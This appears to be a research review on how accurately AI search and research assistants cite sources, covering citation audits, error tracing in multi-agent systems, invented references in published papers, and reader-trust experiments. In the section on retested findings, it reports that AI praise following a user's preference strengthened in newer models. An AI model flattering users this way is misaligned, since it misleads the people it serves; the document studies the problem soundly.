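Differences between the five companies accounted for 88–96% of the variation in each type of failure. Seo and colleagues infer that a company's search system matters more than the model that writes the answer. But models from the same company also share much of their training, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. One result does point to the writing model, because Perplexity's reasoning version distorted 18.0% of its sources, compared with 34.1% for its standard version, though both chose almost the same types of source. The reasoning version also used half as many citations.

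Errors are more common per answer than per citation, because most answers have several citations. Depending on the model, 71% to 96% of answers contained at least one failure. The paper's abstract describes the upper figure as a share of "users", but the researchers counted answers. Many of these failures would be minor for a reader who wanted only the main point, and models could support the same conclusion with good or bad citations. For example, all ten models reached the same conclusion about the vitamin A in fish oil, but the Anthropic models cited the US National Institutes of Health accurately, while the Perplexity and Google models cited marketing blogs and distorted 80–100% of them.

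Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58% of the web addresses. Forums blocked their program especially often, so the researchers argue that the true failure rates are higher than reported. This is reasonable for the rate of unsuitable sources, since forums would often score badly, but nobody knows whether models distort forum posts more than other pages.

### Where in the system the mistakes begin

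A research agent often consists of several programs with different jobs. In Nvidia's AI-Q, for example, a *searcher* collects and summarises web pages, a *researcher* turns the results into notes with citations, and an *orchestrator* writes the final report. A claim can lose its source or its meaning whenever one program passes it to the next.

To find where this happens, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source systems on 20 research tasks. Starting with an unsupported sentence in the final report, they compare it with everything the orchestrator received. If the orchestrator introduced the error, the search ends there. Otherwise, they find the note that the sentence came from and test the program that wrote it, continuing backwards until they find the error or reach the original web page. They sort the errors into four types:

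| Error | What the program did |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Wrote something that the material it received does not support |
| Reliance on uncited input | Repeated a supported claim from a note that had no citation |
| Uncited output | Left out the citation |
| Insufficient citations | Kept some of the necessary citations but not all |

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation problems, and the rest were hallucinations. A claim with a missing citation may still be true and have a source in the system's notes, so these results are better than a single score for unsupported sentences would suggest. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often made up a precise statistic and cited a real source that did not contain it.

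The tracing method partly explains why so many errors are attributed to the orchestrator. When Hirsch and colleagues tested each AI-Q program separately, the researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences and the orchestrator in only 30.9%. Many of the researcher's mistakes never reach the final report. But the tracing works backwards and stops at the first error, so when both programs introduce errors into a sentence, only the orchestrator's are counted.

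Combining sources led to errors much more often than handling one at a time. In AI-Q, 3.8% of extracts from single pages had errors, compared with 62.0% of sentences in summaries that covered all the pages found by a search. This fits Onweller and colleagues' explanation for the harm from deeper searching.

Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tried two repairs on 50 tasks. One replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the pages the notes cited. The other added an instruction to the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each raised the share of fully supported sentences from about 64.5% to almost 70%, and the quality of the reports stayed the same. The standard error on each figure was three to four percentage points, so gains of this size could be due to chance, but the instruction takes almost no effort to add.

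### The same questions for ten weeks

All four studies measure how well an answer matches its sources. An answer can match an outdated page and still be wrong, so it helps to have people who know the correct answer check it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is building a public benchmark that compares chatbots' answers with answers its staff have prepared. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* lists five criteria: factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, up-to-date information, consistency, and balance on civic questions.

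Full Fact published the first results in October 2026 in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The charity's staff had asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind some of the more sensitive questions. But some answers gave old figures or policies as current ones, and several models described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Peters and Chin-Yee found that summaries of medical research dropped qualifications in a similar way. The models also varied in how clearly they attributed claims to sources. In a handful of cases, the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one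 model stopped giving a coherent answer.

Models did worse in the charity's earlier trial. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given misinformation about false claims circulating online, both before and after the charity published articles about them. Questions about recent hoaxes are probably harder than questions about established rules, so the difference doesn't show that the models improved.

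### How far to trust a model judge

Full Fact's staff could mark 22 questions by hand, but Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had to decide about 80,000 times whether a source supported a statement. So, like most auditors, they used a *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's output. People then check a sample of its decisions.

Researchers often report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

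kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a person each mark 80% of citations as supported. If they each did so at random, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Actual agreement of 84% would give a kappa of (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5, which is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

| Audit | What people checked | Agreement with the judge |
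|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Confidence of 100 answers | Correlation of 0.72 |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Support for 100 statements | Correlation of 0.62 |
| Onweller and colleagues | 50–100 decisions about support, to adjust the judge | No rate reported |
| Seo and colleagues | 200 samples for each part of the assessment | Kappa of 0.79–0.88 |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Type of error in 50 sentences | 76% (kappa of 0.62) |

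Hirsch and colleagues' judge agreed with people less than Seo and colleagues' judge did, but the people in Hirsch and colleagues' study also agreed less with one another. Two annotators doing the judge's task there reached a kappa of 0.71, while Seo and colleagues' annotators reached at least 0.81 on a similar measure. So some of the disagreement between Hirsch and colleagues' judge and people probably comes from sentences that are hard to classify.

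A judge's confidence ratings could correlate perfectly with people's even if it rated every answer one point higher than they did. The DeepTRACE audit counts an answer as overconfident only if it gets the top score, so with such a judge, answers that people rated 4 would be counted too. Making 80,000 decisions instead of 800 would not remove this consistent bias, because the judge would repeat it every time.

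Judge errors also tend to make products look more alike. If a judge accepts 90% of supported citations and 20% of unsupported ones, a product whose citations are 80% accurate would score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%, and one that is 40% accurate would score 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48%. The real gap of 40 points would shrink to 28, although the better product would still rank first. The order could change if the judge were more lenient towards one product's style.

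Two audits suggest that a large gap between two models is more trustworthy than the exact failure rate of either. Seo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini distorted its sources in 44.9% of citations and a Claude Haiku model in 12.3%. Onweller and colleagues found that 61.1% of GPT-5 mini's claims and 31.1% of Claude Haiku 4.5's lacked support. The two teams used different questions, judges and definitions, and their failure rates differ greatly, but in both audits GPT-5 mini did worse by 30 points or slightly more.

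### Definitions, questions and changing products

An audit's headline failure rate depends heavily on what the auditors count as a failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI audit in which ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok answered election questions. 90% of the answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, reported such categories separately in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), its test of answers for US voters. It found that 12% of answers could have seriously misled a voter, for example by giving the wrong date for Election Day, and another 16% were accurate but left out something useful, such as a deadline. A combined failure rate of 28% would have hidden this distinction, which matters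 to scholars too because incomplete and false answers need different corrections.

The choice of questions matters as much. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used leading questions for more than half of their test, Seo and colleagues chose subjects in which companies have something to sell, and Full Fact asked about British public life. Most of the DeepTRACE expert questions resemble what a researcher might ask, such as which models hydrologists use most, but the published citation averages combine them with the debate questions. Asking 22 questions every day shows how stable the answers are but doesn't broaden the sample of subjects.

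Results for one product may not apply to another from the same company, so an audit of "Google's AI" would need to specify which product it tested. The US broadcaster NPR and the rating company NewsGuard tested how AI products responded to foreign propaganda. Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that chatbots mostly debunked the false claims, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

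Products can also change during an audit. Seo and colleagues limited this problem by collecting all their answers within 15 days. Full Fact instead repeated its questions, which can reveal changes that a single test would miss. But an outsider who sees an answer change often can't tell whether the company updated the model, the search returned a new page, or the model's wording varied by chance.

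Sources also change. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, 2.1% to 15.5% of citations, depending on the model, led to pages that no longer existed or were unreachable. One model cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, an excellent source for a question about climate projections, but the government had shut down the report's website months earlier.

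## The published record: invented references in research papers

An invented reference harms the literature only if an author copies it into a paper and nobody removes it before publication. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to measure how often this happens. They estimate that papers added to four large collections in 2025 cited about 147,000 works that do not exist. The leading models of late 2026 rarely invent references in tests. The two findings are compatible, partly because the audited papers appeared before September 2025 and their authors used older models.

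### Separating invented references from ordinary errors

A reference can be untraceable for innocent reasons, such as a misspelt title or a book that no database lists. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how many references were untraceable before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and attributed the later increase to language models. They did not try to decide which individual references were invented.

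Three of the collections are preprint servers, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical journal articles. Zhao and colleagues checked the references in four steps:

1. **Extract the title.** They dropped references without one, 18.2% of the total.
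2. **Search two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex.** They accepted near matches, such as titles that differed by up to three characters. This step found 95.1% of the references.
3. **Clean up the rest.** A language model removed news articles, reports and other non-academic sources, and corrected titles that the software had misread. A second search left 1.54% unmatched.
4. **Search Google Scholar.** They accepted a reference if Google Scholar listed the paper itself or at least three records citing it. A single record was not enough, because Google Scholar may list an invented work simply because one paper cites it.

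Suppose that 3 in every 1,000 references failed all four steps before ChatGPT and 7 in 1,000 fail them now. The method counts the extra 4 as invented. An untraceable reference today would then have a 4 in 7 chance of being invented, but the method does not identify which ones are.

To test this reasoning, eight students searched the web for 100 untraceable references from each of the four collections. In every collection, the share they judged to be invented matched the estimate within the margin of error. With 100 references per collection, that margin can reach ten percentage points either way, so the check supports only the rough size of the estimates.

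Subtracting the rate from before ChatGPT matters because software often misreads reference lists. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of survey papers about AI, withdrew its first version's claim that 17% of citations could not be resolved. Errors in extracting text from PDFs had made real references look invented. Zhao and colleagues also took about 30% of their arXiv references from PDFs, but the subtraction removes such errors if they were as common before ChatGPT as after it.

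### The estimate for 2025

| Collection | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data end in August 2025, so Zhao and colleagues fitted a growth curve to the monthly numbers and extended it to December, which gave a total of 146,932 for the year. That total is less exact than it looks because four months are projections and the figure for PubMed Central, which makes up almost two-thirds of the August total, is evidently scaled up from the 10% sample of articles that they checked.

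They call the estimate conservative because their method detects only references whose titles do not exist. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, describes a reference this method would miss, in which the title and venue belonged to a real paper but every listed author was wrong.

Another large audit found far fewer invented references. In a 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues described screening about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central. The librarian Aaron Tay reports that they tried to verify 97.1 million references and identified 4,046 as fabricated, or about one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues estimated the rate for August 2025 at about one in 370. One likely reason for the gap is that the *Lancet* audit covered references with a PMID, the number that identifies an article in PubMed, and many invented references probably don't have one.

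### Which papers contain them and whom they credit

Most of the affected papers contain only a few untraceable references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were untraceable rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were untraceable rose by 0.1 points. This suggests that authors are mixing chatbot suggestions with real references without checking them all, and that few papers are fabricated throughout.

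Invented references were most common in computer science and the social sciences. Within arXiv, they were also more common in subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (correlation 0.44) and in individual papers with such signs. Programs that detect AI writing make mistakes, but a second detection method gave a similar correlation of 0.36.

Papers with invented references tended to have less experienced authors. Their last authors, who in many fields are the most senior, had published 62% fewer papers on arXiv before 2023, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central than last authors on similar papers. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of invented references. Newcomers may know the literature less well, and a small team has fewer people who might notice a mistake.

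By 2025 these authors were publishing about as much as their peers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that chatbots helped these authors produce more papers. But people who began their research careers after 2022 would have few earlier papers whatever tools they used, so the increase is weak evidence that chatbots helped.

Invented references often name real researchers. When Zhao and colleagues could link a name to a real researcher in a related field, that person had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than the researchers named in comparable real references. Male names were also overrepresented by 6.4 percentage points. The matching relied on names and subjects, so some matches may combine several people with the same name, which would inflate their publication counts.

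The real references in the same papers were also skewed towards prominent authors. If chatbots suggested many of them, chatbots could be affecting who gets credit much more than the invented references alone would suggest. But the audit could not identify which real references came from a chatbot, and inexperienced authors may cite famous names more often anyway.

### What moderators and reviewers miss

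Zhao and colleagues also obtained 30,981 submissions that arXiv had rejected. In August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected papers were invented, several times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, the researchers estimate that 78.8% of invented references passed moderation. ArXiv's moderators do not do full peer review and often decide without examining the reference list.

The researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references into PubMed Central and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions after peer review. This estimate covers only papers that journals accepted, so it leaves out any invented references that reviewers kept out by rejecting the whole paper.

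A journal's standing offers limited protection against invented references. Rates were clearly lower in the most cited tenth of biomedical journals and clearly higher in the least cited tenth, but showed no steady trend in between.

Audits of peer-reviewed computer science conferences found the same problem. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) counted a reference as a failure if the work did not exist or if it was real but its author list was largely wrong. Usually less than 1% of references failed, but about one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and USENIX Security had at least two likely failures. Some of the likely failures were in award-winning papers.

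In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 had at least one invented reference, and half of those came from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* reports that confirmed cases at SIGCSE TS, a computing-education conference, rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. These numbers are small, but invented references were still reaching print after the larger audit ended.

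### Tests of newer models

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. They tried to find every work it cited and found that 55% of the citations were fake. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) gave the same prompts to newer models. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some models still did. In a commentary on the study, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) describes the rate of invented references in the best current models as at or approaching zero.

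This was one of 50 widely cited findings about language models that Queen and Zou retested. They used 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they repeated the original set-up, fitted a trend line by release date, and compared the line's value at the end of September 2026 with the original effect. They called a finding "expired" if no more than a fifth of the effect remained.

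| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Inventing references; miscounting letters |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Hallucinating in niche subjects; inventing software packages |
| Persisted | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Praise that follows a user's preference |

A finding can be labelled "expired" while the problem persists. If the effect is simply the share of fake references, the threshold is a fifth of 55%, or 11%, so the finding would expire even if one reference in ten was still fake according to the trend. Individual models could be worse than the trend. The near-zero results for the leading models are therefore better evidence of progress than the label.

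When Queen and Zou tested references, they checked only whether the cited works exist. Models can also cite real works that do not support their claims.

### Why papers and tests give different pictures

The best-supported explanation is timing. Zhao and colleagues' data end more than a year before Queen and Zou's newest models came out. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* quotes the *Lancet* researchers' estimate of 100 to 200 days between submission and publication, so a journal article from August 2025 could easily contain references generated by a model released in 2024.

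This delay does not fully explain why the steepest rise began only in mid-2024. Two hundred days after ChatGPT's release was mid-2023, and arXiv papers do not have to wait for peer review. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search tools and research assistants, which collect citations automatically, may have caused the later rise. This is conjecture, and the benchmark tests by Fan and colleagues count against it, because web search removed most of the bad references. The *Lancet* researchers say the rise in their own data may also have come from more activity by paper mills, which sell fake research papers, or from changes in which journals PubMed Central includes.

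A simpler possibility is that more authors began asking chatbots for references. If the share of suggested references that were invented fell from 20% to 5% while authors accepted eight times as many suggestions, the number of invented references would still double. The link between AI writing and invented references fits this explanation, but nobody has measured how many references authors take from chatbots.

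Experiments also support a role for the topic. In a study published in *JMIR Mental Health* in late 2025, Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews. Petrova (2025), in *Study finds nearly two-thirds of AI-generated citations are fabricated or contain errors*, reports that errors were more common on less familiar and highly specialised topics. Of the 176 references, GPT-4o invented 35 (19.9%), according to Tech.co's *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time*. Another 77 were real and accurate, which leaves 64 real works with errors in the reference. (Tech.co mistakenly gives 141, the number of real works, as the number with errors.)

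Topic probably still affects how often newer models hallucinate, because Queen and Zou found that hallucination in niche subjects had decreased but not disappeared. Researchers are more likely than most users to ask about niche subjects, so tests with general questions may make a chatbot look safer for research than it is.

Authors may also be using weaker or free models, or good models with search switched off. Both are plausible, because some models still invent references and search clearly helps. But the audits cannot show which tool an author used, so there is no direct evidence for either explanation.

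Better models will not remove invented references that are already in published papers. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, points out that references to non-existent works were common before chatbots, and cites an estimate that only about 20% of authors read the papers they cite. The rest probably copy references from other papers. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite them. An author who checks only that Google Scholar lists a title could therefore pass on someone else's invented reference.

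Invented references can also survive from an author's early drafts. Retraction Watch describes a psychologist who used AI among other tools while revising a paper over several years. She deleted some invented references but kept others to check later, in case they were real and hard to find. By her account, she then submitted the wrong draft. Such a paper could contain references generated by a much older model than the one its author uses now.

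### Checks and penalties

The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* calls the scientific community's response patchy. It reports that arXiv now threatens authors with a one-year ban if they submit unchecked chatbot output, including invented sources. The *Lancet* researchers want publishers to check references automatically before peer review and to screen papers already published. They also recommend adding integrity information to article records and giving fabricated references their own category in research misconduct databases.

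Russinovich and colleagues have publicly released RefChecker, their automatic reference-checking program, and one scan of a conference cost about $0.04 per paper. An author could run such a check before submitting, when a mistake is still easy to correct.

But people need to review the results before anyone is punished. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented. Its approach was deliberately cautious, so some of the others may also have been invented. Still, a conference that rejected every paper with a suspicious reference would probably have punished many honest authors for typing errors.

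## Experiments with readers: how hedges and citations change reliance

Authors who publish references invented by a chatbot could often have caught them with a quick search. To find out what makes people rely on chatbots, researchers have varied the hedges, citations and length of answers and recorded how readers responded. Readers generally become more cautious when a chatbot hedges, though less so in some languages. Citations make readers more trusting, even though few people check them.

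Early experiments used English. In 2024, Kim, Liao and colleagues examined how hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." affect reliance and trust, and Zhou and colleagues ran their small trial of plain and boosted answers. Later studies have also tested other languages, given readers wrong advice and paid them for accuracy.

### The same readers in two languages

For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with only the start of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's...", and the participant chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. Because the answer was missing, participants had little except the wording to go on.

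Readers relied on replies with boosters (words that express certainty) 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. They also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so they may be less likely to take a hedge as a sign of doubt. GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese, using weak expressions such as "I think" in 59% of its answers, compared with about 4% in English. Someone who only counted hedges would wrongly conclude that Japanese readers were safer.

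Rathi and colleagues estimated the danger by multiplying how often boosted answers were wrong by how often people relied on them. For GPT-4o, the result was 11.7% in Japanese (14.9% × 78.9%) and 7.5% in English. These figures are rough, because the error rates came from multiple-choice exam questions and the reliance rates from geography questions. The calculation also leaves out hedged answers, which made up most of the Japanese answers.

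Terranova and colleagues asked speakers of seven languages how much certainty each wording expressed, which measures how people interpret hedges, not how they act on them. Averaged over all wordings, the range of certainty was 39–61% in English, 47–69% in Italian and 34–60% in Japanese. But GPT-5 mini wrote the wordings separately in each language, so some of the difference may come from the phrases rather than the readers.

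The researchers also excluded people who rated a strong wording below 40% or a weak one above 60%. This removed three of the ten Hindi speakers and two of the ten Chinese speakers. This rule excludes people who answered carelessly, but also people who ignore hedges, so ordinary readers may disagree more than the published ranges suggest.

Japanese speakers in this study read strong wordings as weaker than most others did, yet the bilingual speakers relied on them more in Japanese than in English. Both results could be right if Japanese readers need less stated certainty before they act. A developer adapting hedges to a new language should therefore test both how readers interpret a phrase and whether it changes what they do.

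### Longer explanations and better-matched wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to judge how likely a chatbot's answers were to be right. Some participants saw the model's normal explanations. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

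| Questions and model | Model's internal confidence | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| Multiple choice, PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| Short answers, GPT-4o | 78% | 59% |

The models' internal signals separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the explanations conveyed little of that information to readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

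Other participants saw answers that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants' confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty, so they noticed the hedges. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although long explanations made them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (54%, compared with 57% with no explanation). Scholarly answers are usually long, so they may gain credibility from their length alone.

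Telling a model to sound unsure can also make a good answer worse. When asked what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity, but under this instruction it added that the carts "may not necessarily have the same direction". That doubt was unfounded, because two carts that are stuck together must move in the same direction.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They reanalyzed their existing ratings, keeping only those from cases where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. In those cases, participants judged the model's accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The real benefit could be larger, because the hedges participants had seen were unrelated to the model's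 confidence, which gave them no chance to learn that hedges could be informative.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, which agreed with the model's 82% of the time. When they disagreed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Matched wording helped participants judge the model better but did not improve their accuracy, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A scholar who can search the literature could make more use of the same warning.

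### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

A chatbot that always offers an answer may discourage users from admitting ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

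In the first two experiments, people without AI declined 36% and 44% of the questions. When they could ask the AI for advice, they declined only 6% and 3%. Later experiments added payment for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. These are the results of the fourth experiment, which reminded people of the payment before every question:

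| Condition | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Payment made people somewhat more careful with the AI. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined to answer more often and got more answers right. But they still declined far less often than people without AI. At these rates, someone with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, and someone without it about 3 cents.

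AI advice also raised confidence. In the third experiment, average confidence without payment was 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people who could use it. In the fifth, the advice appeared automatically, as it does above many search results, and the share of questions declined without payment fell from 35% to 1%. (One sentence in the paper reports that payment improved accuracy when AI was unavailable, but the figures show that it did so when AI was available.)

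The AI's advice was wrong, so good information can't explain why people answered more. Asking it was not necessarily foolish, since they may have known from experience that chatbots are often right. Marcoccia and colleagues did not compare the AI's wrong answers with wrong answers from a person or a website, so the effect may not be specific to AI.

They also did not vary how the advice was worded, and hedged advice might have left more people willing to decline. They counted a tentative reply such as "green?" as an answer, so they did not distinguish people who repeated the AI's suggestion with a question mark from people who stated it as fact, a difference that would matter in scholarly writing.

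### Citations that few readers check

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links from a web search for the answer's text, while others saw unrelated links from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

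Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one. They trusted answers with random citations significantly less than answers with relevant ones, so they did notice some of the bad citations. The paper's abstract omits this difference and reports only that citations raised trust even when they were random.

Participants had to move the mouse over a link's number to see its address, and they did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Counting this as checking is generous, since it does not require opening the page. People who checked tended to trust the answer less, perhaps because they already doubted it or because they began to doubt it after seeing the address.

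In a much larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search answers on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Adding references raised trust in the answers and willingness to share them. Invalid references, such as invented or broken ones, had the same effect as valid ones.

The two experiments differ on whether readers notice bad references, probably because the references were bad in different ways. A link taken from someone else's question often looks out of place, while an invented reference can look relevant. Auditors of search assistants have found that most bad citations in real products also look relevant, so readers have to open and read the cited page to notice the problem.

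### Researchers as participants

Researchers seem to pay more attention than other users to whether citations fit. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 20,000 votes from researchers, who asked questions about the literature and chose between two answers with citations. The 102 researchers in the first stage had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers. *Search Arena* (2025) collected similar votes from general users of AI search.

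Both teams estimated how features of an answer affected its chance of winning. In the table, zero means no effect, and a negative number means the feature lowered that chance.

| Feature | General users (*Search Arena*) | Researchers (*SciArena*) |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the answer | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
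| Greater length | 0.33 | 0.141 |

General users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, while researchers penalised the irrelevant ones. This doesn't prove that the researchers read the sources, because an answer that misuses its sources may have other faults that an expert can see. A language model also decided which citations were supporting. *SciArena* standardised the format of the answers, which may have reduced the influence of appearance.

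Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the *SciArena* votes and separated the effect of citation count from that of source variety. Researchers preferred answers that drew evenly on more sources, but with variety, length and content held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. This may explain the small positive effect in the original analysis, since answers with more citations often draw on more sources.

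Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in 169 comparisons from a second collection, ResearchQA, judged by annotators with PhD-level training. These annotators also penalised answers whose numbered citations did not match the reference list, by about 10 percentage points per standard deviation. Four language models that judged the same answers showed no comparable penalty, so a developer who replaces researchers with model judges could lose this check. All these results are correlations, since nobody added or removed citations to see whether the researchers' votes changed.

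The evidence is mixed. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that the number of citations had "an almost decisive effect" on votes between literature reviews. Reviews with many citations beat those that discussed fewer but more important works. The reviews with longer reference lists may also have covered more, which is a legitimate reason to prefer them.

### Too few hedges or too many

Without hedges, readers have little reason to doubt a wrong answer, but warnings can also reduce trust in sound information. Li and Aral tested this by highlighting parts of some AI answers to show how certain the model was. Each participant in this part of the experiment saw two versions of the highlighting, on different answers. One marked only uncertain passages, in orange, and the other also marked confident ones, in green. Both versions reduced trust, but orange alone reduced it more.

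According to the paper's abstract, highlighting lowers trust "whether that confidence is high or low". The experiment cannot support this, because no answer had only green highlighting. Participants also rated each answer as a whole, so they may have doubted only the orange passages, as the designers intended. More worryingly, highlighting reduced both clicks and the time people spent on the answer. A warning should ideally send readers to the sources, but here it seems to have made them lose interest. References increased both clicks and time spent.

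Hedging does not always reduce trust. Rathi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xu, Song and Lee in which a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust. A reader may see moderate caution as a sign that the speaker has thought about the evidence.

An invented example shows why the placement of hedges matters more than their number. A chatbot makes 100 claims, 80 of them true. Readers rely on 90% of plain claims and 30% of hedged ones. In the last two rows, the chatbot hedges 30 claims, including 15 of the 20 false ones.

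| What the chatbot does | True claims relied on | False claims relied on | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges nothing | 72 | 18 | 20% |
| Hedges everything | 24 | 6 | 20% |
| Hedges 30 claims | 63 | 9 | 12.5% |
| Hedges the same 30, but readers rely on 70% of hedged claims | 69 | 15 | 18% |

Hedging everything removes two-thirds of the errors and two-thirds of the useful information, so the claims that readers still accept are no more reliable. Selective hedging halves the errors and keeps most of the true claims. Much of that benefit disappears if readers discount the hedges, as the Japanese results suggest some do.

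Whether an unnecessary hedge or an unhedged error is worse depends on what the reader does next. Someone choosing papers to read may skip a useful paper because of an unnecessary hedge, but would lose only a few minutes to an unhedged error. For someone copying a figure into a manuscript, the unhedged error is much worse. A hedge that gives the reason for doubt, such as "only one small trial has tested this", would help both readers more than "this may be true" because they would know what to check.

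### From quiz questions to scholarly work

Most of these participants had no special knowledge of the subject and were judging a single answer. Researchers are probably less likely to accept a wrong answer in their own field, because they often know enough to spot an error, can consult the literature and have a reputation to protect. Outside their field, they may behave much more like the lay participants.

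Education and interest in a subject may not protect readers much. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who rated their own knowledge of a topic more highly were not significantly better at judging the model's answers. In Li and Aral's experiment, references raised trust less among people with a college degree, but these people already trusted AI answers more. Professional readers also miss errors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that most of the invented references in one set of biology preprints survived peer review.

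The *SciArena* votes come closer to scholarly work, but they measure which answer researchers preferred, not which claims they would have used. Voters also saw two answers side by side with the sources available, which may have made them more critical than someone reading a single answer before a deadline. In a separate trial, four researchers spent an hour with each of several research tools and objected when ChatGPT and Perplexity cited blogs or news articles. Researchers can notice the wrong type of source from the link alone, but it is harder to catch a relevant paper that doesn't support the claim.

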